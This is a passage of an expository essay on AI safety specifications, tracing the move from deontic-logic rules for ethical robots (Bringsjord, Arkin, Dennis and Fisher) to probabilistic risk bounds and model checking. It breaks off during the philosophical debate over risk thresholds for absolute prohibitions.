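# From obligations kept or broken to limits on the probability of harm in AI safety specifications

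## What a safety specification says and how it can be met

A safety specification is a precise statement of which behaviour or effects of a system are acceptable. Engineers write them for airbags, pacemakers and spacecraft, and researchers now write them for robots and other machines that select their own actions. Some specifications are strict rules that forbid the machine from ever doing certain things. Others set a risk bound, an upper limit on the probability of a stated harm over a stated period or number of uses.

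The two kinds have different origins. Early work in machine ethics, the field concerned with making machines behave morally, favoured strict rules. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed that a robot should perform an action only if there is a proof that the action is permissible. The proof was to be in a deontic logic, which has operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Limits on probability came from computer science, where probabilistic model checking is used to compute, from a model of a system, whether the probability of an event stays within a limit. The technique began in the 1980s as a way of showing that randomised algorithms were correct (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, *Probabilistic Model Checking*, 2025), and later spread to networks, safety-critical hardware and robots.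 *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) then argued for broadly similar quantitative guarantees for advanced AI.

A few definitions are needed to explain why researchers turned from strict rules to numerical bounds, how far they have done so, how such a bound can be computed, and how useful it is in an open-ended environment, where nobody can list or model all the possible situations in advance.

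### System, surroundings and requirement

A machine can be proved safe only with respect to a model of the machine, a model of its environment and a property to check. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists these as the three inputs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that produces such proofs. The verifier, the procedure that does the checking, returns yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a possible run of the system in which the property fails. The paper's example is a car with automatic emergency braking, where a camera and a neural network detect objects and a controller applies the brakes. The property to check is roughly that the car keeps a safe distance from everything else on the road. Whether it does depends as much on what other road users might do as on the brakes and the network.

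The world model is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that without one, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, for example that a robot's controller never commands more than a certain speed. Whether the robot causes harm also depends on the floor, the brakes and the people in the corridor. The logical tradition also needs a description of the surroundings, so Bringsjord and colleagues put formulas about the robot's workplace, such as the floor plan of the hospital, alongside the formulas of the ethical code.

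The verdict "this robot is safe" means that the robot meets a specific requirement as long as its surroundings behave as the model describes. If the hospital moves the robot to a children's ward where people run, the proof is still mathematically valid, but it may no longer apply to the robot.

Formal specifications have traditionally been Boolean, meaning that a system either satisfies them or violates them. Henzinger (2013), in *Quantitative reactive modeling and verification*, objected that this is too coarse for practice. Of two incorrect programs, one may misbehave less often or less severely, and an engineer would like to be able to express the difference. Henzinger also pointed out that adding probabilities does not by itself remove the yes-or-no verdict, because a probabilistic verifier normally checks whether a model meets a requirement with a certain probability. A specification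 that sets a numerical bound on risk therefore still gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the system stays within that bound.

A ban on collisions applies to every run of a robot, since each run either contains a collision or does not. Replacing the ban with a bound on the risk of collision means judging the robot's behaviour across all its possible runs, and no single run can satisfy or break that bound.

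### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic needs only one basic notion, and the usual choice is obligation. Write O*p* for "it is obligatory that *p*", where *p* is some statement such as "the robot delivers the medicine". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the traditional definitions of the rest:

- *p* is forbidden if it is obligatory that not-*p* (O¬*p*);
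- *p* is permitted if it is not obligatory that not-*p* (¬O¬*p*);
- *p* is optional if neither *p* nor not-*p* is obligatory.

Forbidding the robot to enter an isolation room is thus the same as obliging it not to enter. If obligations never conflict, every statement is exactly one of obligatory, forbidden or optional. Real ethical codes can break this assumption.

The pattern copies the older logic of necessity and possibility, except that what is obligatory may not happen, because agents sometimes violate their obligations, whereas what is necessary is always true. "The robot ought not to hit anyone" remains correct even while the robot is hitting someone. An obligation alone therefore gives no assurance about behaviour, and a safety argument has to add a link between what the robot ought to do and what it does. Bringsjord and colleagues propose to create this link by building the robot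 to act only on proofs of permissibility, and to stop and refer the matter to human overseers when the automated reasoning reaches no verdict.

These definitions also treat every statement as either forbidden or not, and they do not cover an action that occasionally leads to a forbidden result.

### Two requirements on a hospital robot

HCA Florida JFK Hospital has robots that carry specimens, medications and equipment, according to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*. A robot of this kind might bring medicine from the pharmacy to a ward, along corridors it shares with patients, staff and trolleys. Its owners might require that it never collide with a person, or that the probability of such a collision stay below a stated limit.

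No robot can satisfy "never collide" taken literally, because a person can always walk into a robot that is standing still. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem with, among other properties, passive safety, which requires that no collision happens while the robot is moving. If there is contact, the robot must have already stopped before the other party ran into it. To prove this, Mitsch and colleagues modelled the robot's discrete decisions together with differential equations for its motion, and used a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks mathematical proofs. The obstacles in the model can move in any way, as long as they stay under a known maximum speed.

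A passively safe robot can still stop where someone already moving fast cannot avoid hitting it. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved a stronger property, under which the robot leaves others enough room to avoid the collision themselves. As is common in verification, the stronger guarantee requires more assumptions about the environment, in this case a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time for the obstacles.

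The evidence that a system meets a strict requirement is a deduction that covers every run the world model allows. The deduction involves no probabilities, so the designer has to know what people might do (for example, how fast they can move) but not how often they do it. A single genuine counterexample refutes the claim that the system meets the requirement.

The risk bound requires more information, including the probabilities that a person steps out of a doorway, a sensor misses an outstretched leg, or the wheels slip on a wet floor. Somebody also has to decide what period or task the limit covers and what counts as a collision. For a robot that makes many deliveries a day, a limit per delivery is very different from a limit per year, and a brush against a sleeve may or may not count as a collision. Industry has conventions for some of these details. Safety integrity levels, which underlie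 technical standards for safety-critical systems, specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe how engineers use probabilistic model checking to assess them.

The evidence for a risk bound is a calculation showing that the probability of a collision, given the world model, stays below the limit. One collision does not refute the bound, because a bound above zero allows some chance of a collision. This makes the requirement easier to meet but also harder to enforce. After an accident, the robot's owners can say that it was one of the rare cases they had allowed for, and only a longer record will show whether they were right.

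### States, actions and policies

The usual world model for such calculations is the Markov decision process, in which an agent chooses actions and each action leads to next states with given probabilities. A state describes everything the model includes about the situation at one moment, such as where the robot is, whether a person is near, and whether the medicine is on board.

The hospital floor can be drawn as a grid in which each square is a state and a counter marks the robot's position. Arrows lead out of each square, one for every action available there, such as "go on", "wait" or "take the other corridor". Each arrow splits into branches for the possible outcomes, with thicker branches for more probable ones. A thick branch leads to the next square, a thinner one loops back because a trolley was in the way, and a very thin one ends in a square marked "collision". The probabilities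 of an arrow's branches add up to 1. The hospital mission in *QANAD* (2024), a framework for analysing plans of action by probabilistic model checking, could be drawn this way. Its robots can reach a patient's room through two corridors joined by a door, or through a single corridor that is usually busier with people and trolleys.

*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) defines a Markov decision process by a finite set of states, including a start state; a set of actions; a function that gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and available action; and labels such as "hazard" and "goal" for the states of interest. The probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action, so if it matters that the robot bumped its sensor ten minutes ago, the modeller has to make the damaged sensor part of the state.

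A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation, such as waiting in a certain square when a person is near. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call it a strategy, and allow it to depend on the whole journey so far and to pick actions at random. An event has one definite probability only once the policy is fixed. For example, the probability that a robot has a collision in a corridor depends on how it drives. Without a fixed policy, there is a range of probabilities, from the lowest that any policy can achieve to the highest.

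A designer can therefore use the method either to look for a policy for the robot that keeps the probability of a collision under the limit, or to check that the limit holds under every possible policy. The second result is much stronger, and is preferable when some of the open choices in the model are made by an adversary or anyone else whose behaviour the designer does not control.

Both hospital requirements can be checked using the same drawing on squared paper. To check a strict ban, the verifier only has to find out whether any chain of branches leads from the start to a square marked "collision", however thin those branches are. To check the risk bound, the verifier also needs the thickness of each branch, which represents its probability, and any error in thickness carries over into the calculated risk.

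### Proofs and estimates

Discussions of AI safety often fail to distinguish between a proof that an event cannot happen, a proof that its probability is below a limit, and an estimate of its probability from tests.

A proof of impossibility shows that the world model allows no run containing the event. With a proof of a bound, such runs may exist, but their total probability is shown to be at most a certain value. If the calculation is correct, that value is a sound bound, meaning that the true probability cannot exceed it if the stated assumptions hold. Dalrymple and colleagues treat a proof of impossibility as the special case where the sound bound is zero. This is exact for a finite model over a finite number of steps. Over an unlimited future, an event can have zero probability and still be possible. For example, a fair coin tossed forever has zero probability of landing heads every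 time, but no rule excludes that outcome.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes several tasks that are all called testing in simulation, including falsification, which searches for a disturbance that makes the system fail, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A falsification search that finds no failure is weak evidence of safety, because it may have missed one. An estimate of the failure probability is more informative, but it comes from a sample. Its margin of error holds with a stated confidence, and the true probability can fall outside that margin if the sample is unlucky. A sound bound doesn't have this sampling risk, but it can be wrong if its assumptions are.

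Statistical model checking is a form of estimation, although its name suggests proof. A computer simulates the model many times and counts how often the event occurs. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) applies the method to a mobile service robot in health care, using a model that includes the physical and mental condition of the person the robot deals with. The method's statistical guarantees cover sampling error, which is the distance between the estimate and the true value in the model. They don't cover error from differences between the model and an actual patient.

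Trials with a real robot in a real corridor avoid the second problem because the corridor replaces the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that the conditions of the trial must resemble the conditions of use, which they often will not for capable AI systems in a changing world, and therefore rank sound bounds above every kind of test. That ranking seems right when the world model is good, but when it is poor, a rough count from the corridor may well be closer to the truth than a sound bound computed from wrong probabilities.

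Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification can show that a model contains no errors of the specified kind, but not that the model is realistic. Their theorem is that collisions never occur "as long as the robot fits to the model". They therefore turn their proofs into monitors, programs that run on the robot and check whether its behaviour still matches the model used in the proof.

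## Proving that a robot's acts are permissible, 2005 to 2016

From 2005, Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, tried to make it possible to prove whether an ethical code permits a robot's action, such as switching off a patient's life support. Proofs about whether a delivery robot can hit someone rely instead on speeds and braking distances. In their 2006 paper, they require a robot to take only permissible actions, and to perform every action that is obligatory for it except where obligations tie or conflict.

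Human overseers choose the ethical code, and Bringsjord and colleagues express no preference among ethical theories. A hospital could mix them, with a utilitarian rule for doses of painkiller and a strict duty-based rule on mercy killing. Someone then translates the code into formulas of a deontic logic and adds two more sets of formulas, one for general truths (such as that "later than" is transitive) and one for the particular workplace. A program uses all three sets to search for a proof that a proposed action is permissible. Overseers must be able to read the proofs because they may need to step in, so Bringsjord and colleagues favour natural deduction, a style in which one supposes something and works out what follows, much as mathematicians do. Bringsjord (2006) gave a blunter reason for keeping people involved, that machines are "such dim reasoners", in the slides of a talk titled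 *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*

### Standard deontic logic and Horty's alternative

The simplest candidate is standard deontic logic, which adds the operator O ("it ought to be the case that") to ordinary propositional logic. It has three axioms:

- A1: every tautology of propositional logic holds;
- A2: O(P → Q) → (OP → OQ);
- A3: OP → ¬O¬P.

It also has two rules of inference:

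- from P and P → Q, infer Q;
- from a proof of P, infer OP.

Under A2, if a conditional and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent. For example, if it ought to be that an injection comes with a written record, and the injection ought to happen, then the record ought to exist. A3 rules out contradictory obligations. The last rule applies only to statements already proved, such as that the robot either is or is not in the pharmacy, so it does not imply that whatever happens ought to happen.

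This logic does not represent agents. "It ought to be the case that the patient gets her medicine" does not specify who should give it to her, which makes the logic a poor basis for controlling a robot. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore turned to a logic that the philosopher John Horty had published in 2001, which has two operators for agents. Ought(α, P) means "agent α ought to see to it that P", and Does(α, P) means "α sees to it that P". The first differs from "it ought to be the case that α sees to it that P". For example, it might be good if a certain nurse won the lottery, but the nurse has no duty to win it. In 2004 Yuko Murakami supplied axioms for Horty's logic and showed that it is decidable, so an algorithm can always determine in finite time whether a formula is a theorem.

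### Two robots in intensive care

The worked example is set in an intensive care unit in 2020, which was then fourteen years away. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but should gradually regain her strength. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain, and the drug that controls the pain is very expensive. Each robot could do one bad thing. R1 could end H1's life support without authorisation (called *term*) so that her organs can go to five people who will otherwise soon die. R2 could hold back the painkiller (called *delay*) to save the hospital money.

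The overseers have four candidate codes. In this example the letter O names a code and not the operator.

- J → Ought(R1, *term*)
- J⋆ → J ∧ Ought(R2, *delay*)
- O → Ought(R2, ¬*delay*)
- O⋆ → O ∧ Ought(R1, ¬*term*)

J is a harsh utilitarian code for the first robot, and J⋆ extends the harshness to the second. O is close to common sense about the second robot, and O⋆ extends the same decency to the first. The two robots' choices combine into four outcomes, each with a mark for how good or bad it is:

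| R1 | R2 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| keeps life support on | gives the painkiller | +!! |
| keeps life support on | delays the painkiller | − |
| ends life support | gives the painkiller | −! |
| ends life support | delays the painkiller | −!! |

The overseers assume that each code in turn is in force and check whether the program can prove the outcome +!!. It can do so only for O⋆. O⋆ includes O, which obliges R2 not to delay the drug, and also obliges R1 not to end life support. If both robots do what they ought to, both good actions happen, and the first row of the table gives +!!. O alone implies nothing about what R1 does, so the program cannot complete the proof from it. J and J⋆ oblige R1 to end H1's life support, which does not lead to +!!, the best outcome.

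Bringsjord and colleagues get from what the robots ought to do to what they do by assuming that they meet all their "stringent" obligations. This means that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P, then it sees to it that P. Showing that the obligations in the example are stringent takes a further proof, which a human guides with interactive software. The assumption would be false for a robot with a jammed gripper or a bug in its controller.

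The outcomes carry marks instead of numbers on purpose. Numbers, the paper explains, might suggest that the method judges outcomes in a utilitarian way, and it is supposed to work for any ethical theory. An order of merit is enough as long as each pair of actions leads to exactly one outcome. Suppose, though, that delaying the painkiller killed the patient one time in a thousand. Somebody would then have to decide how much worse a death is than a night of pain, and the marks contain no answer. (What a duty requires under that kind of risk is a problem in its own right.)

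The result is also less surprising than the formal method makes it seem, since a human attached +!! to the outcome in which neither robot misbehaves, and O⋆ is the only code that forbids both misdeeds. The example shows that a computer can reason about codes in this way, but it gives little indication of how well the method would work on a code of realistic size.

### The case for proof

Bringsjord and colleagues consider logic a natural choice for ethical robots because ethicists already use it to argue and computer science grew out of it. Their most important argument for safety concerns trust. They think trust in software can be justified either by running it on test cases and observing the results or by proving that it will behave as expected. Testing relies on induction, which can lead to a false conclusion about future behaviour even when every trial has succeeded. Bringsjord puts this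 more strongly in his slides: "Enumerative induction will get us killed." In the paper, he and his colleagues are more measured and allow that somebody may find a good approach without logic.

The point about induction is correct, but it is a weaker argument for proof than it seems. A proof about a hospital ward relies on premises such as which patient is on life support and whether a bottle contains what its label says. These premises come from observation, which is fallible in the same way as testing. Tests can also support a limit on how often the software fails, even though they cannot show that it never will.

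Bringsjord and colleagues mention probability once in the paper, when they state their goal of a methodology that "maximizes the probability" that a robot behaves in a certifiably ethical way. They never compute that probability or set a limit for it. They evidently saw that proof could not remove all the uncertainty about a robot in a complex environment, but their method had no way to represent the uncertainty that remained.

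### When somebody has already broken a rule

The first of three limits that the paper admits is the most serious for the logic itself. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic fails in a perfectly ordinary situation. The version in the paper concerns a surgeon called Jones. Let *s* be "Jones performs lifesaving surgery" and *t* be "Jones tells the patient that he is going to". There are four premises:

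1. O*s*: Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. O(*s* → *t*): it ought to be that if Jones performs it, he tells the patient he is going to.
3. ¬*s* → O¬*t*: if Jones does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient he is going to.
4. ¬*s*: Jones does not perform it.

Nothing about this is inconsistent in English. In standard deontic logic, however, a contradiction follows in four steps:

5. By A2, premise 2 gives O*s* → O*t*.
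6. With premise 1, that gives O*t*. Jones ought to tell the patient.
7. Premises 3 and 4 give O¬*t*. Jones ought not to tell the patient.
8. By A3, line 6 gives ¬O¬*t*, which contradicts line 7.

This is dangerous for a robot that acts on proofs, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. A robot with these four premises could prove that any action is permissible, including ending a patient's life support.

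The two duties clash because Jones ought to tell the patient in the world where he does his duty and operates, but ought to keep quiet in the actual world, where he has already failed to operate. Standard deontic logic has a single operator for both duties and cannot express that the second exists only because of the breach. Rewriting premise 2 in the same form as premise 3, as *s* → O*t*, removes the contradiction, but premise 2 then follows trivially from premise 4, because a conditional with a false first half counts as true. It would hold even if Jones had no duty to tell anyone anything. Other logicians have introduced a conditional operator, O(*p*/*q*), for "it ought to be that *p*, given *q*", in several competing systems.

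Bringsjord and colleagues were trying to adapt and mechanise logics for such duties. They acknowledge that their own two conditions do not cover situations that are already immoral. Even if robots never did wrong, the people working with them would, and a hospital robot must be able to respond when a nurse has skipped a dose.

The second admitted limit is speed, because richer logics are slower to reason with. The plan was to translate everything into first-order logic, for which fast provers existed, and the paper estimates that a code and its background would need no more than four million formulas. Later small-scale results are encouraging. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, simulated an AI that decides whether to lock a gun. On an ordinary laptop, their prover took less than a second to show that the AI must lock an attacker's weapon,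 and three seconds to show that it must not lock a police officer's. By then the rules included a numerical threshold, since their version of the doctrine of double effect, an old principle about actions with both good and bad effects, requires an action's net goodness to exceed a fixed positive amount.

The third limit is that humans must be able to state the code. The 2006 paper calls its approach "impotent" where they cannot, and recommends against building robots for life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can express the governing principles in plain language. Even a plain sentence can be hard to formalise. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, that a robot may not harm a human being, requires statements about all robots, all humans and all states of affairs, which the logic used in the intensive-care example cannot express.

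### A governor for weapons

Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology worked on armed robots, a domain where lawyers had already written many of the rules. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes an "ethical governor" for these robots, named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes the robot's behaviour and the hardware that carries it out, and examines every proposal to use lethal force.

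The governor stores prohibitions from the laws of war and both prohibitions and obligations from the rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may or must use force. Each rule has an English description and a logical form. One protects cultural property by forbidding an attack when the statements "the target has been discriminated" and "the target is near a cultural landmark" are both true. The group used ordinary first-order logic because the laws of war are fairly explicit about what they forbid and require. They thought deontic logic was better suited to health care, which requires deeper reasoning.

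Before a weapon fires, the governor goes through these checks in order:

1. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty.
2. No prohibition may apply. A single one is enough for a veto.
3. At least one obligation to use force must apply.
4. The software then searches through weapons, targeting patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage. If the damage is still out of proportion, the robot does not fire.

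When the governor vetoes a proposal, it notifies the robot's planning software and the human operator. The third check makes the governor stricter than the Rensselaer programme, where an action need only be permissible, because Arkin's robot may kill only when a rule of engagement requires it.

The prohibitions have no exceptions, but the robot checks them only if its certainty about the target reaches a threshold that somebody sets before the mission. If the robot's certainty figures are accurate, that person has in effect decided how often it may be wrong about whom it is shooting at. So one of the best-known rule-based systems included a probability threshold, although Arkin and colleagues did not present it as a limit on the probability of harm.

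They ran a prototype of the governor through scenarios in a simulator but offered no proof that it works. In Robohub's interview *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017), Arkin said that the system was never meant for use in the field. He also said that the approach suits only narrow situations, such as clearing a building, because nobody can yet capture all the laws of war, let alone all of human morality.

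### Checking that an aircraft makes the least bad choice

A weapon can always hold its fire, but an aircraft that has lost its brakes on a runway has no such harmless option, and every available action may break some rule. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, wrote software for an unmanned aircraft in this position. They treated ethical rules as soft constraints, which the aircraft may violate when it has no better option, and ranked them by how serious it is to break them. Harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. Each phase of flight has its own more specific list.

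In normal operation the aircraft follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots follow. If it has no plan, or its plan is not working, it requests new ones from a route planner, which labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate. The software selects the plan whose worst violation is least serious. If the worst violations of two plans are equally serious, it compares their other violations.

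When its brakes fail, the aircraft can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of the airport staff, or go straight on into a manned aircraft crossing its path. It turns left. In a second scenario, it is low on fuel and can land in a field with power lines, in a field with people, or on an empty public road. Landing on the road or in the field with power lines would damage critical infrastructure, but that field also has other objects to hit, so the aircraft chooses the road.

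The 2013 paper then verifies such choices by model checking, in which a program explores all possible runs of a system. In the scenario, an intruder approached head-on. The Rules of the Air require a turn to the right, and when that fails the aircraft can turn left, make an emergency landing or return to base. The intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so the checker covered every order in which plans might be tried and fail. It confirmed four properties, one for each ethical concern in the scenario. Together these show that whenever the chosen plan violates a concern, every other plan still available violates one at least as serious. Each check explored 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds on a desktop computer. It remained unclear whether the method would scale up.

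A longer article followed in 2016. Dennis and Fisher (2018) summarise its result similarly in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, saying that the software violated a principle only when its other options were worse.

This is progress on the problem that Chisholm raised, because the aircraft still has guidance after it has had to break a rule. But the result depends on the plans' labels, which in these experiments came from simple stand-ins for a planner, written by hand for each scenario. The labels also record only that a plan might violate a concern, not how probable or severe the violation would be. A plan with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person therefore ranks below one that is certain to wreck the aircraft.

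### A correct choice and a 72% chance of falling

A related study, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015), gave a probability as well as proofs. It started from an experiment at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in which a small robot tried to stop "humans", played by other small robots, from falling into a hole. The robot could do this by moving towards them, which made them swerve. It simulated each action open to it and scored the predicted results, rating a fall as worse than a collision. It succeeded every time with one human, but with two it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

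To make verification possible, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt the scenario as a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. They proved that a human never falls if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them. They could not prove that the humans never fall under any circumstances, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person in danger. They also exported the model to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, and used it to calculate that the first human never falls and the second falls with a probability of 0.71875.

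Afterwards they separately tested the part of the software that makes the ethical choice, by giving it four abstract actions with every possible combination of predicted outcomes. Model checking proved that it selects an action that leaves a human in the hole only if all the other actions would too.

So software that provably makes the right choice each time still fails to save one of the two humans in almost three quarters of runs. No human is in danger at the start, so the robot first moves to the far corner, the closest it can safely get to its goal, which puts the hole between it and the second human. It evaluates one action at a time and cannot foresee that a harmless move now will leave it with only bad options later. The paper notes that the exact figure reflects a crude model in which the robot can cross the grid in a single step. Still, the problem is apparent from the probability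 of losing a human and not from the proof that each choice is correct.

Researchers have not settled which property a proof about machine ethics should establish. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) observes that researchers often classify a system's choices simply as ethical or not, and cites ranking the options as a less black-and-white alternative. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, still present the question as a challenge to the field, because some dilemmas have no agreed solution and asking the people affected what they value is not enough to guarantee a correct system. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, keep the older three-way classification, applying model checking to actions that they label obligatory, permissible or forbidden.

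### Seeing the situation correctly

A robot that must not attack civilians has to be able to recognise them. Briggs (2012), in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, argues that even a perfect ethical reasoner would fail if it received the wrong description of the situation. Briggs illustrates this with a deliberately trivial rule that the robot must not knock down a tower of soda cans belonging to someone other than its operator.

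A robot refuses an order to knock down a red tower that belongs to someone else. When ordered to drive straight ahead with the tower in front of it, however, it drives into the tower, because it has no rule connecting the two actions. Its designers add one. The operator then says that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, and the robot knocks it down. The designers make the robot rely on its sensors, so the operator claims that the owner has given the tower away. A final version rejects claims from anyone who has ordered something forbidden, which makes it useless to honest people who merely forgot which tower was whose. The ethics never requires more than a single rule, and all the difficulty lies in perception, prediction and judging what other people intend.

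The systems in this field mostly avoided that difficulty. Dennis and Fisher found in their 2018 survey that the case studies either used very simple ways of turning sensor data into logical statements or were supplied with the statements. Arkin and colleagues explicitly assumed that a robot could tell targets apart in battle, but conceded that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected that machines with more sensors and faster processing would eventually do it better than soldiers, and they wanted a robot that is unsure of its target to go and find out more before shooting. Briggs also thinks the problems are solvable in principle.

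The best reply, which does not depend on such forecasts, is to divide the work. A proof about the ethical component establishes that the robot chooses correctly given what it believes, however bad its cameras are. Engineers can then examine the cameras and the predictions separately, with methods suited to them. Dennis and Fisher propose an architecture of this kind, in which a central component applies the ethical rules and several others each gather evidence on one ethical feature, such as safety or privacy. If something goes wrong, investigators can also tell whether the robot misread the situation or chose badly, which is hard when a single opaque program both interprets the situation and chooses the action.

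I find no answer in this reply to the question of how safe the whole robot is.

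## What happens to a strict obligation when outcomes are uncertain, 2006 to 2024

A robot that must never injure a patient usually has to choose among actions that might injure one. The drug it carries may be mislabelled, or a child may run into it at a corner. Most of the proofs in machine ethics avoided this difficulty by giving the robot a definite belief about what each action leads to. Some moral philosophers face the same difficulty because they defend absolutist theories, which hold that certain kinds of act are wrong no matter how much good they would do. Immanuel Kant took this view of breaking a promise, and Elizabeth Anscombe took it of knowingly punishing an innocent person. Such a prohibition is easy to apply when someone knows exactly what she is doing, but much harder when an act has a 2% chance of being the forbidden kind.

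Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three rules that an absolutist could adopt. If *p* is the probability that an act is of the forbidden kind, the act is wrong regardless of its benefits:

- whenever *p* is above 0;
- only when *p* is 1;
- whenever *p* is above some threshold *t* between 0 and 1.

The first rule forbids almost everything. Any action might break a promise that the agent has forgotten making, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that driving a friend to the airport carries some risk of killing a pedestrian. Because outcomes are almost never certain, the second rule permits nearly any action. Suppose a man loads five of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger. Under the second rule, he does not break an absolute ban on killing, since the stranger had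 a one in six chance of living.

Engineers can use the first rule because their models assign a probability of exactly zero to many things that could happen, such as a person running faster than the top speed Mitsch and colleagues assumed. A robot can then satisfy the rule if the model is right.

A probability threshold looks like a sensible compromise. An absolutist might permit an act only if its chance of killing an innocent person is below 0.1%, and set other thresholds for lesser duties. Arkin and colleagues' governor for armed robots already included a similar check on how certain the robot was of its target.

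### Two permitted shots

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith published the best-known objection to thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. Under his moral theory, he should shoot a skier who is doing this on purpose, but he is absolutely forbidden to kill one who has no idea of the danger. He cannot tell whether either skier is acting on purpose.

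Suppose the threshold is 5% and each skier independently has a 3% chance of being innocent. The marksman may then shoot each skier, considered separately, and perhaps he must, since ten lives are at stake each time. But the chance that both skiers are guilty is 0.97 × 0.97, or 94.1%, so if he shoots both, the chance that he kills at least one innocent person is 5.9%, which the rule forbids. Two independent acts that each carry a risk *p* carry a combined risk of 2*p* − *p*², so with a 5% threshold, the rule permits each act but forbids doing both when *p* is between about 2.5% and 5%.

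Nobody can add up the risks of several acts without knowing how they are related. If the skiers are friends who either planned this together or are equally ignorant, the combined risk of killing an innocent person stays at 3% and the verdicts don't conflict. If the innocence of one would prove the guilt of the other, the combined risk rises to 6%. Jackson and Smith's objection to the threshold still holds, because they need only one case in which it gives conflicting verdicts.

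A defender of the threshold might insist on judging each shot separately. Jackson and Smith reply by giving the marksman a single bullet and enough skill to hit both skiers with it. That leaves one act to judge, with a risk of 5.9%. The defender would then have to allow the marksman to kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one, which is hard to believe.

The threshold violates a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases where the acts interfere with each other. For example, a bomb-disposal officer may cut the red wire or the blue wire, but the bomb explodes if she cuts both. The principle does not cover this case, because once she has cut the blue wire it is no longer appropriate to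 cut the red one. The marksman's case is different because his first shot does not change the effects of his second.

Perhaps the shots interfere in a different way, because the first uses up most of an allowance of risk. Huemer tests this idea on the criminal courts. Suppose there is an absolute ban on punishing the innocent, with a risk threshold of 5%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or one in 20,000. This is far more cautious than any real court. But if every convicted defendant carries a risk close to that limit, the chance that at least one of them is innocent passes 5% after about 1,030 convictions and becomes a practical certainty over millions of trials. An allowance that covers the whole system would forbid almost any system of criminal justice in a large country. An allowance for each juror has odd results too. One jury might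 need to be only 95% sure of a defendant's guilt, while another that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need to be 99% sure.

Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, extends the argument into a chain of eight premises. The first is that a person may run a 1% risk of killing someone innocent in order to save ten others. If so, a thousand people may each do this separately, although the chance that somebody innocent dies is then 99.996%. If a thousand people may, one person may do it a thousand times in her life, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons or a single master button. In the remaining steps, the separate buttons are removed, the risks are arranged so that exactly ten innocent people are certain to die, and she learns their names. The chain concludes that she may kill ten named people for certain to save ten thousand, which contradicts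 an absolute ban on killing the innocent. An absolutist therefore has to reject a premise, but rejecting any of them makes a large moral difference depend on something trivial, such as the number of buttons.

The objection succeeds against any threshold that applies to each act separately, because such a threshold, however low, does not limit the total risk across many acts. For example, a rule might allow a weapon to fire whenever the chance that its target is wrong is at most 1%. If the weapon fires on a hundred targets, each with exactly a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of attacking at least one wrong target without ever breaking the rule.

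### Replies that keep the threshold

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, answer that the threshold should apply separately to each person who might be wronged, because a duty not to kill rests on what an individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to a 3% risk, which is under the limit, and the pair is not a further individual who could object to the combined risk of 5.9%. In the original case, the marksman may therefore shoot both skiers, however many bullets he uses.

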